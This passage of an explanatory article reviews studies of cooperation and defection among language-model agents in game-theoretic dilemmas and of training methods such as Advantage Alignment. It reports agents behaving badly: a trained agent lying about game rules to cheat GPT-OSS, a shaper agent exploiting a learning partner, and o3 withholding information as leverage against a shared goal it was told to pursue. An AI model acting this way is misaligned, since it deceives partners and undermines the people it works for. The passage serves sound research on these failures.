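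Some of GPT-4o's losses came from randomising. The models could answer with probabilities instead of a single move, and GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then randomised to "stay unpredictable". It did this even in one-shot games, where short-sightedness can't be the cause because there are no later rounds.

### Partners with a record

When partners changed every round, early defection was more widespread. All the models except Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In later rounds, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers with no record.

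This second pattern weakens the incentive to build a good reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when its partner cooperates. If partners look only at a player's last move, cooperating is worthwhile when it raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by at least 62.5 percentage points, since 0.8 × 2 × 0.625 = 1. If the models rewarded cooperation less than that, defecting was the better choice, and the group would be stuck in a bad equilibrium that no single model could gain by leaving.

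However, partners lacked a record only at the start, so a general decline in cooperation over time could also explain the result of the comparison with newcomers.

A higher chance of future rounds (δ) seemed to reduce the share of the possible gain that the models achieved, even though it should make a good reputation more valuable. In the simple version of the prisoner's dilemma, they achieved 54% of the possible gain at δ = 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. The researchers call this counterintuitive.

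The scoring may explain part of it. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each by the chance that a real game would have reached it, so the first round counted for about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 but a little over 10% at 0.9. If cooperation starts high and then falls, a lower δ raises the score even when the models play the same way. In the fuller version, the figures were 47%, 36% and 41%, with no steady trend. Results for repetition hardly depended on δ.

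Extra information about partners' earlier partners didn't help either, although it lets a player recognise justified punishment. The models discussed their uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies in 58% of their explanations under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Tewolde thinks the models may have struggled partly because they had no way to agree on what counted as a good or bad record.

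### Gossip and similarity scores

Reputation can sustain cooperation much better when agents describe what happened to them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this in a donation game, where one player can give up some of its payoff to give another a larger benefit. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never help its donor in return. Cooperation could survive only through indirect reciprocity, where agents help those who have helped others.

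Without any public information, donors gain nothing by donating, and the four models that the researchers class as reasoning models never donated. When recipients could post public messages about their donors, from praise to harsh criticism, the same models donated 69% to 100% of the time. Four chat models donated 0% to 36% of the time without these messages and 60% to 99% with them. The reasoning models mostly stopped donating when the game had a known last round.

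As expected, these models also generally cooperated more when later payoffs carried more weight, especially the reasoning models. Agents that still defected tended to write about the immediate cost and the fact that this recipient could never repay them. This reasoning was short-sighted because it overlooked what future donors would hear, in a group where others reward a good reputation.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced each message with a one or a zero. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals, and even with an agreed meaning, some models did worse than with gossip. This supports Tewolde's explanation for the weak results in *CoopEval*, although the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the games and the value of δ. Gossip was also robust to some abuse. Most models earned more than a pair of attackers who always defected, praised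 each other and spread false criticism.

Reputation can affect cooperation even in single rounds with strangers. Jung and colleagues found that their small models cooperated more with strangers who had a high public score, and that the reasoning models were more selective about cooperating.

Another signal, similarity to the partner, does not depend on future rounds. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar their decisions were to their partner's, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%.

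Decision theorists disagree about whether cooperating is in a player's interest here. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating looks better when b is above one half. This reasoning treats the player's choice as evidence of what the partner will do. A player who counts only what its choice causes will still defect, because it can't change the partner's move.

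When Kundu and colleagues calculated scores from the models' answers to questions about morality or personality, pairs achieved about 72% of the possible gain. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more when the prompt said that a high score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. A random score gives no evidence about the partner's choice, so cooperating because of it is a mistake on either view. A dishonest partner could also exploit this behavior.

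### Which models spread

Users may switch to whichever model earns them the most. *CoopEval* simulated how this would affect cooperation, starting all six models with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more against the current population gained share from those that earned less.

In one-shot play, selection removed the occasional cooperators, and the average gain fell from 7% to 2% of what was possible. When games were repeated, the average rose from 59% to about 99%, and with mediators and contracts it reached nearly 100%. Cooperative models do well against one another, so as they spread, they meet more partners who reward cooperation, and exploiters have fewer cooperators to exploit. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started as the second-best earner and ended as the second-worst.

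The simulation reused payoffs from matches already played, with three repetitions per combination. The models didn't learn during it, and no new model could enter. The rise to 99% therefore shows that the best earners among these six models also cooperate with each other, but not that a population of cooperators could resist a model built to exploit them.

Other simulations suggest that the result depends on clear information and small groups. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) had four recent models write cooperative, neutral and aggressive strategies for a long prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped and two-thirds of the population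 started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs. They would take over in 67% by chance alone, so the noise mostly erased the advantage of cooperating.

Group size mattered even more in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Simulated users chose a model and told it to write either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy, then tended to copy users who earned more. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to make up 81% to 91% of the population, and the groups got only 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible total to the best. Groups of four got 57% to 91% of the way.

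A selfish player has little reason to cooperate in the larger groups. In the public goods game, a contributed point returns half a point to the contributor in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, where one player's defection is also hard to notice. Because these rules rewarded free-riding, selection spread it.

Whether cooperation grows over generations also depends on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donor game and the better-earning half of each generation advised the next. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. The experiment couldn't rule out that the models simply drifted in these directions each time they wrote new strategies.

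### Changing the rules or the model

Tewolde argues for changing the rules instead of relying on prompts, because whoever runs a marketplace for agents can't control what users tell their agents to do. A well-designed contract gives even a distrustful, short-sighted agent a reason to cooperate.

The agents still have to understand the rules. GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain with mediators, partly because it often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. Claude and both versions of Gemini achieved 85% or more. Coming up with good proposals was less of an obstacle, since one well-designed contract or mediator was often enough for the whole group.

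Agreements also need someone to enforce them, and how they are written matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model had to cross a board on which each player might need coloured chips that only the other had. Without a contract, players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but on average across six models they failed to keep 32% of these promises, by choice or because they had run out of chips. Contracts enforced by a program raised the pair's reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

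Contracts written in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, could leave players worse off than having no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal 46% of the time with such a contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a contract enforced by a program. The models seem to have relied too heavily on the written agreement and stopped making the extra trades they still needed.

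A higher total doesn't mean that every agent gains, either. On boards where only one player needed help, the program-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, so the stronger player had little selfish reason to sign. In *CoopEval*, Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected without a contract. Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages varied a lot between repetitions, but they show that a model can lose more than it gains by signing a contract.

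Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the game. *CoopEval* presents the traveler's dilemma as two sellers choosing a price, and the cooperative outcome is for both to charge the highest price.

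## Training that teaches models to defect, and training that does not

In *CoopEval*'s simulation, users who kept switching to the best-earning of six fixed models ended up with cooperative ones. Training changes the models themselves, and in social dilemmas the standard method, reinforcement learning, tends to make them defect. A model plays many games, and the training program makes a move more likely if it led to more points than usual and less likely if it led to fewer. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* to train copies of several small language models against each other. All of them ended up grabbing as much as they could, and they earned less than they would have by cooperating. When the researchers changed how the program credits each move, one model learned to cooperate in most runs.

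### Why learners drift towards defection

If a partner cooperates with probability p regardless of what the player has done before, defecting earns 1 + p more points per round than cooperating under the usual 5/3/1/0 payoffs. The gain is largest, at 2 points, when the partner always cooperates. Qwen made the same calculation in the experiment by Jung and colleagues. Training against such a partner also leads to defection, without doing the calculation, because defecting keeps earning more points than cooperating.

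Cooperating earns a player more over time only if the partner reciprocates strongly enough. Let d be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate in the next round if the player cooperates now. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to a player who also cooperates in that round and 4 to one who defects, so it is worth 3.5 on average to a player who does each half the time. If p is one half and points in the next round count for 90% as much, 0.9 × 3.5 × d must be at least 1.5, the average gain from defecting now, so d must be at least 0.48. A partner who cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation and 40% of the time after defection has a d of 0.2, which is well short of that.

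Two learners who start with weak reciprocity will therefore both learn to defect before either has a reason to reciprocate more. The timing of the rewards makes this worse, because defecting raises a player's score in the same round, while cooperating raises it only later, when many other moves have also affected it. Once both players always defect, a player who cooperates in a single round just loses a point, so training gives neither a reason to start cooperating again.

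### Earlier learning programs

Researchers met this problem long before language models. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested programs that learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how many points each move will bring in each situation. Every program learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat partner. The programs had trouble only when the partner was learning too, and in that case those that saw more history and explored for longer did best. Later papers often cite the experiment as showing that such learners end up always defecting, but the results were more mixed.

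*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, two Q-learners that remember only the previous round learn to cooperate by playing win-stay, lose-shift.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the learning rule itself. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how the two players play, and V₁ the first player's expected total. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A learner using their method, LOLA, instead tries to raise

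V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because the partner learns from how the player treats it. So a LOLA learner can find out that punishing a defection now makes the partner less likely to learn to defect.

In the game Foerster and colleagues used, each player scores −1 per round when both cooperate and −2 when both defect. After 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. A selfish player also had reason to adopt LOLA, because it scored higher than ordinary learning against both kinds of opponent: −1.28 rather than −1.99 against an ordinary learner, and −1.04 rather than −1.54 against a LOLA learner.

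However, LOLA is impractical for language models. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, and even a small language model has billions. In its basic form, LOLA also requires access to the partner's parameters.

### Three games with the same result

Language models start training with an advantage over these programs. The five models that Pal and colleagues tested, for instance, nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation and rarely did after a partner exploited them. Piche and colleagues tested whether such habits would survive reinforcement learning by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on three ten-round games.

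The first game was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The researchers labelled the moves A and B and never named the game, so that models would be less likely to rely on what they had read about it.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player says how many of each type it wants. If the claims for a type add up to more than ten, the program divides the ten items in proportion to the claims.

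Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls. Each hat is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, each book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and each ball is worth 10 to both. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they share the balls equally, each gets 150 points. If both claim everything, each gets half of each type of item, worth 105 points.

Piche and colleagues designed the third game, Trust-and-Split, to include conversation. There are ten coins, and each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1. Neither knows who has the winning hand until they talk. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want, and the program divides the coins as in the previous game. After the round, both players see the hands and the claims.

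If Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, their combined score is highest if both name their hands truthfully, Alice claims all ten coins and Bob claims none. Alice then gets 100 points and Bob gets nothing. If Bob also claims all ten, each gets five coins, so Bob gains 5 points and Alice drops from 100 to 50. Bob may have the winning hand in a later round, and if he claimed none earlier, Alice can then do the same for him or refuse to.

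The rules give the following average points per round. In the two dividing games, cooperating means leaving items to the player who values them more and claiming half when the values are equal, and defecting means claiming everything. The last column gives the lowest δ at which cooperating with a grim-trigger partner earns at least as many points over time as defecting, even in the round where defecting is most tempting.

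| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only defector | Only cooperator | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 | 0.33 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 | 0.18 |

In training, points in the next round counted for 90% or 96% as much as points in the current one, so a reciprocating partner would have made cooperation worthwhile in all three games. Every model still ended up greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' average scores began above 1 point and drifted down towards 1. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored better than greedy play before they became greedy, while Llama and Gemma began with low scores and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, agents told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

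The drift is more likely to come from how the models learned than from the fixed length of the games. When games always lasted ten rounds, the models could have learned when the end was coming and reasoned backward from it, but the researchers report no difference when they trained on games of random length.

By the end of training, each copy always defected, which was the best response to a partner that did the same. The mistake came earlier, when the training program credited each copy for defecting as if the other would keep playing the same way. As a result, each copy earned 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma, when both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

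### Crediting moves that help a helpful partner

To avoid this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). The method assumes that the partner is learning to raise its own total and tends to choose the moves it expects to add more to that total. If so, a player can influence what the partner learns by responding to a helpful move in a way that benefits the partner. This makes the helpful move more rewarding for the partner, and so more likely in the future.

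The method uses a quantity called the advantage, which is how many more points a player collected from a given round onwards than it usually would, with later points counting for less. Let Aₜ be the player's own advantage in round t and Bₜ the partner's. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the move in round t more or less likely according to Aₜ alone. Advantage Alignment uses

Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).

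The bracket adds up how well the player has done in earlier rounds, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The program multiplies this sum by the partner's advantage in the current round. The number β sets how much the added term counts, and at zero the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. The term has these effects:

| How the player's recent rounds went | Moves that help the partner | Moves that hurt the partner |
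|---|---|---|
| Better than usual | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than usual | Less likely | More likely |

This favors the same behavior as tit-for-tat, because players often do well when their partner cooperates and badly when it defects. For example, if cooperating now gives the player an advantage of −0.2 and the partner an advantage of 1, ordinary training would make cooperation less likely. With the values used for the prisoner's dilemma (β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9), if the player's advantage in the previous round was 1 and earlier rounds were average, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9, or about 0.41. The total becomes about 0.21, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the player's advantage in the previous round was −1, the total is about −0.61, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training would.

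The added term rewards the player for helping its partner only after the player itself has done well, and for hurting the partner after the player itself has done badly, so it doesn't make the player care about its partner's welfare. Duque and colleagues showed that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two players' advantages, and proved that the added term vanishes once the players reach an equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the term can't move players out of it, and the method has to prevent them from reaching it.

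β also has to be chosen with care. If it is too small, the agents turn greedy as before. If it is too large, an agent can raise the added term by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers used the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play in each game.

### Comparing like with like

Calculating an advantage requires an estimate of what a player would usually earn. In Trust-and-Split, a player's points depend heavily on whether it gets the winning hand, so a lucky draw could make a bad move look good. Piche and colleagues therefore ran games in groups that shared a random seed, so every game in a group had the same sequence of hands. They compared each game's result with the average of the others in its group. Differences within a group came only from how the agents played.

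They also saved earlier versions of the agent. In half of the training games, the agent faced one of these instead of its current self, so that it wouldn't learn to play well only against its latest version. Because they trained with LoRA, which leaves most of the model unchanged, each saved version took up little space.

The researchers removed parts of Qwen 2.5 7B's training one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives the average points per round when the agents played against themselves.

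| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the saved versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the same-seed comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The added term was the only component that mattered in all three games. Without it, every run turned greedy, even though the agents still trained against saved earlier versions of themselves. Training against those versions mattered in Split No-Comm, and the same-seed comparison mattered in Trust-and-Split. The comparison could not have mattered in the prisoner's dilemma, because that game has no random element.

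### Cooperative without being easy to exploit

A simpler way to train cooperative agents is to reward each one for both players' combined points. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum of 50. But against greedy agents they earned 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. A player who claims all the coins whenever it has the winning hand can expect at least 25, so these agents must sometimes have given up coins that they valued more than their partner did.

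This table shows what each kind of agent earned against each kind of partner in Trust-and-Split:

| Agent trained on | Greedy partner | Summed-reward partner | Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own points (greedy) | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Both players' points, summed | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Each column of these figures shows which agent a selfish user should choose for a given partner. Against a summed-reward partner, the greedy agent earns slightly more than the others, so selfish users would have a reason to exploit a group of such cooperators. Against an Advantage Alignment partner, another Advantage Alignment agent does best. It does slightly worse than a greedy agent when the partner is greedy, but that loss is much smaller than its gain when the partner reciprocates. If every partner is either greedy or an Advantage Alignment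 agent, Advantage Alignment is the better choice when the chance of meeting an Advantage Alignment partner is above about one in ten.

In Split No-Comm, the trained agents earned 82.0 points against partners who always claimed everything, close to the 82.5 that two greedy players get. An unconditional cooperator would have earned 68.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents lost only the first round to a defector, before they had seen it defect. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators in Split No-Comm, earning 134 points to the cooperators' 102.7. That was more than the 127.5 they would have earned from full cooperation, but less than the 141.7 from constant greed.

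The researchers also told an untrained Qwen to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the other two games, where the model has to work out what cooperating means in each round.

### Teaching the next learner to cooperate

Piche and colleagues then froze a trained agent and let a new Qwen agent learn against it by ordinary reinforcement learning, with only its own points as reward. The new agent learned to cooperate. The same method had made Qwen greedy when it played against a copy of itself, so whether the method favors defection depends on the partner. A fixed partner that reciprocates strongly makes cooperation the higher-scoring choice from the start, as tit-for-tat did for Sandholm and Crites' programs.

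When the partner was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at a low reasoning setting, the new agent learned to exploit it instead. The new agent's score began to pull ahead after about 50 training steps. In some rounds, GPT-OSS had rock and the new agent had scissors, but the new agent insisted that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS agreed. In one such conversation, GPT-OSS reasoned about arithmetic and didn't consider whether its partner might be deceiving it. An agent trained against GPT-5 nano learned the same trick, although the researchers ran that test only once.

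GPT-OSS made the opposite mistake from short-sighted defection and kept cooperating with a partner that gave it less and less in return. Exploiting a model was also cheap. Training the agent that beat GPT-5 nano took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in model access fees.

These tests don't rule out that some partner could exploit an Advantage Alignment agent. The new learner was another copy of the same small model, and a stronger model might find weaknesses that it missed.

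### Where the method fails

In each of the two dividing games, the agents became greedy in two of the eight Qwen runs, and one run was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. The averages above include these failures. If the agents in the two failed Trust-and-Split runs earned the greedy amount, the other six runs must have averaged about 46 of a possible 50 points. In the failed runs, the probabilities that the training program calculated for a model's words diverged from those the model had used to produce them. The agents then stopped following the required format, which also slowed their training.

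The method has worked only with Qwen 2.5. When the researchers tried Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Adjusting the settings for Olmo might have prevented this.

All three games have two players, so the results don't show whether the method would help when several agents share a lake, where one agent can't punish another for overfishing without also hurting the rest. The training program also needs the partner's rewards, though the agent doesn't need them after training. They are easy to get when both players are copies of one model, but a company training its agent against a competitor's would not normally have them.

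### A wider range of partners

Training may be able to avoid defection without an added term. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks, not language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, defined by the same five probabilities that Pal and colleagues used to describe language models. Nobody told the network which kind of partner it had.

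With this mixture, the networks learned to cooperate under both a standard learning method and a new one that the researchers designed. They ended up defecting against each other when they trained only against another learner or when they knew from the start who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation as a series of steps, and they tested each one separately. A network that plays against many different strategies learns to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. That makes it vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner cooperates just often enough to make giving in worthwhile. When the researchers trained a new network against an adaptive one, the new network learned to extort the adaptive one. But when they trained two extorting networks against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

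Piche and colleagues' agents also practised against a range of partners but turned greedy without the added term, perhaps because those partners were all earlier versions of one agent. If an agent is already drifting towards defection, most of its saved versions will be drifting too, whereas strategies chosen at random include many that reciprocate. Nobody has yet tried the wider mixture with language models in these games.

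### Exploiting a partner that is still learning

An agent that accounts for how its partner learns will not necessarily cooperate. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. When both copies were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each per round.

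The researchers then trained one copy with a method they call ShapeLLM. Its partner still learned after every game of 20 rounds, but the ShapeLLM agent, or shaper, learned only after five games and could see how often each outcome had occurred across them. Its training therefore rewarded it for changing how its partner would play in later games.

The shaper earned 3.96 points per round, almost the maximum, and its partner earned 0.10. At first, both agents cooperated often. The shaper then cooperated much less, held steady for a while so that the partner would keep cooperating, and finally almost stopped. Its partner could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting, so its training had taught it to cooperate when it should have stopped. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of the current game did not help it exploit anyone, which suggests that the summary alone doesn't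 explain the shaper's success.

No other strategy could have earned the shaper much more, so its defection was not short-sighted. To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to raise the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then earned 5.88 points and its partner 2.86. But with that change, the shaper earns more by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting against one, so it is no longer tempted to defect. When they instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of both players' points, it cooperated while its partner defected. Summed rewards produced the same weakness in Trust-and-Split.

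Shaping was more useful in the stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone for a smaller, safer reward. Most pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares and averaged 1.30 points. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner, because it earned the most when both hunted the stag.

### The wrong lessons from simpler games

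Models can also learn to defect from written advice, with no change to their parameters. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tried to prepare agents for a ten-round public goods game with punishment by having them play simpler games first. The agents ran on Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. They played a short two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player one, then a three-round public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts.

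| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Three-round public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three simpler games, in random order | 182.0 |
| All three simpler games, in the planned order | 153.6 |
| The planned games, with neutral advice | 251.1 |

The full course cut payoffs by 27.4%. The last row shows that the games themselves did not cause the drop. When the researchers replaced Claude's lessons with general advice, such as to consider the options carefully, agents that had gone through the same games earned more than those with no preparation.

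Claude's lessons were reasonable for the games they came from, since a three-round prisoner's dilemma leaves little time for cooperation to benefit the players. But the agents applied them to a longer game, where cooperation could benefit them. One DeepSeek agent cited the earlier games as its reason for defecting from round one, before any partner had acted. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined from agents given Claude's lessons, compared with under 5% from agents given neutral advice.

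Part of the loss may have come from punishment instead of defection. The paper reports a cooperation rate of zero for both sets of lessons, even though their payoffs differed by almost 100 points. In a separate test of the same game, letting the agents exchange one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Costly punishment is the likely reason payoffs fell while contributions rose. The researchers didn't try lessons written by people or a course that starts with games where cooperation works.

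### Training that has nothing to do with games

The ordinary training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant can lower cooperation too. Liu and colleagues found that long records of past rounds reduced cooperation more in small models after this training than before it. In their public goods game, they also varied how much a player lost by cooperating, returning from 80% down to 40% of each contributed point. The table shows how often the models contributed when they could see 40 past rounds.

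| Stage of training | 80% returned | 40% returned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Also trained on example answers | 43.2% | 33.7% |
| Further trained on preferences or rewards | 42.2% | 31.4% |

Most of the drop came from training on example answers, where the models imitate text and earn no points for defecting. Training can therefore make models less cooperative even without reinforcement learning in a social dilemma. But the fine-tuning of Mistral on forward-looking reasoning showed that training by imitation doesn't have to have this effect.

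The high rates in the first row also don't reflect better strategy, since the raw models hardly reacted when contributing became three times as costly. In another game, where players could pay to benefit others, the raw models cooperated about 54% of the time whether the total benefit to the others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. The later versions did respond to the cost of contributing, as a selfish player should, but they contributed less and so earned less on average.

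## Telling short-sighted defection from other failures

Some models don't cooperate even when they would lose nothing by cooperating. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) simulated a company in which ten copies of a model could help one another at no loss to themselves, and told them to maximise the company's total revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the tasks they could have. Short-sightedness can't explain this, because an agent gained nothing by refusing to help, even in the current round.

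### Helping for free

The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. The agent earns $10,000 for every task it submits and then gets a new one. On its turn, it can request pieces, send pieces it holds and submit finished tasks, all without limit. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. A public directory shows which agents hold each piece.

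The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Pieces requested in one round arrive in time for the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, and ten agents can finish about 200 in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, because copies of the pieces spread, so agents sometimes already had what they needed.

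An agent earns the same whether it sends a piece or withholds it, so T equals R in the grim trigger formula and the lowest δ that sustains cooperation is zero. An agent that cared only about its own score in the current round would have no reason either to help or to refuse, so the instruction to maximise total revenue should lead it to help.

Yadav and colleagues ran eight models, mostly from 2025, five times each. They also ran two partly automated versions. In one, a program made all the requests that agents should make, and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. The first three columns below give the tasks completed as a share of 204. The last gives the share of agents' private notes that mentioned withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first.

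| Model | Normal play | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests | Notes about withholding or leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
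| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

More capable models did not do reliably better. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but o3 did far worse than o3-mini, a less capable model. More time helped o3 only a little. In 30 rounds, it completed 80 tasks, about a quarter of what the best policy achieves.

### Unwilling or unable

o3 could do the work, since it completed 95% of the possible tasks when the program answered its requests. In normal play, its agents sent truthful answers to only 60% of requests. If a task needs four pieces from other agents and each request succeeds 60% of the time, all four arrive at the first attempt only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). o3's notes suggest that much of this was deliberate. One described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market and the agents were all supposed to be raising the same total.

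GPT-4.1-mini seems to have failed because it was unable to carry out the job. Even when the program answered every request, the model completed only 14% of the possible tasks. In normal play, it submitted just 11% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces. It also almost never mentioned withholding in its notes.

Yadav and colleagues class o3-mini with o3 as a model that chooses not to share, because its result fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests, but the other evidence suggests otherwise. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, and its notes rarely mentioned leverage. When the program made the requests, o3-mini still answered 77% of them but submitted only 61% of the tasks it had the pieces for. A wish to withhold information doesn't explain why an agent would leave its finished tasks unsubmitted. The program sent each agent about seven requests a round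 at the start, and more as copies spread, so o3-mini may have lost track of its tasks. The same may be partly true of o3, which submitted only 43% of its finished tasks in that version.

Some of o3's withholding may also come from a misunderstanding. One of its agents planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need". But senders keep their copies. The prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't mention this and uses the word "transfer" for sending. An agent could have found out by checking its own list after sending something. Until it did, it might have thought that helping meant losing whatever it sent.

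### What helped each model

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes. The first spelled out the best policy in the prompt. The second paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the average number of tasks completed, out of about 204.

| Model | No change | Explicit policy | Sharing bonus | Less information |
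|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

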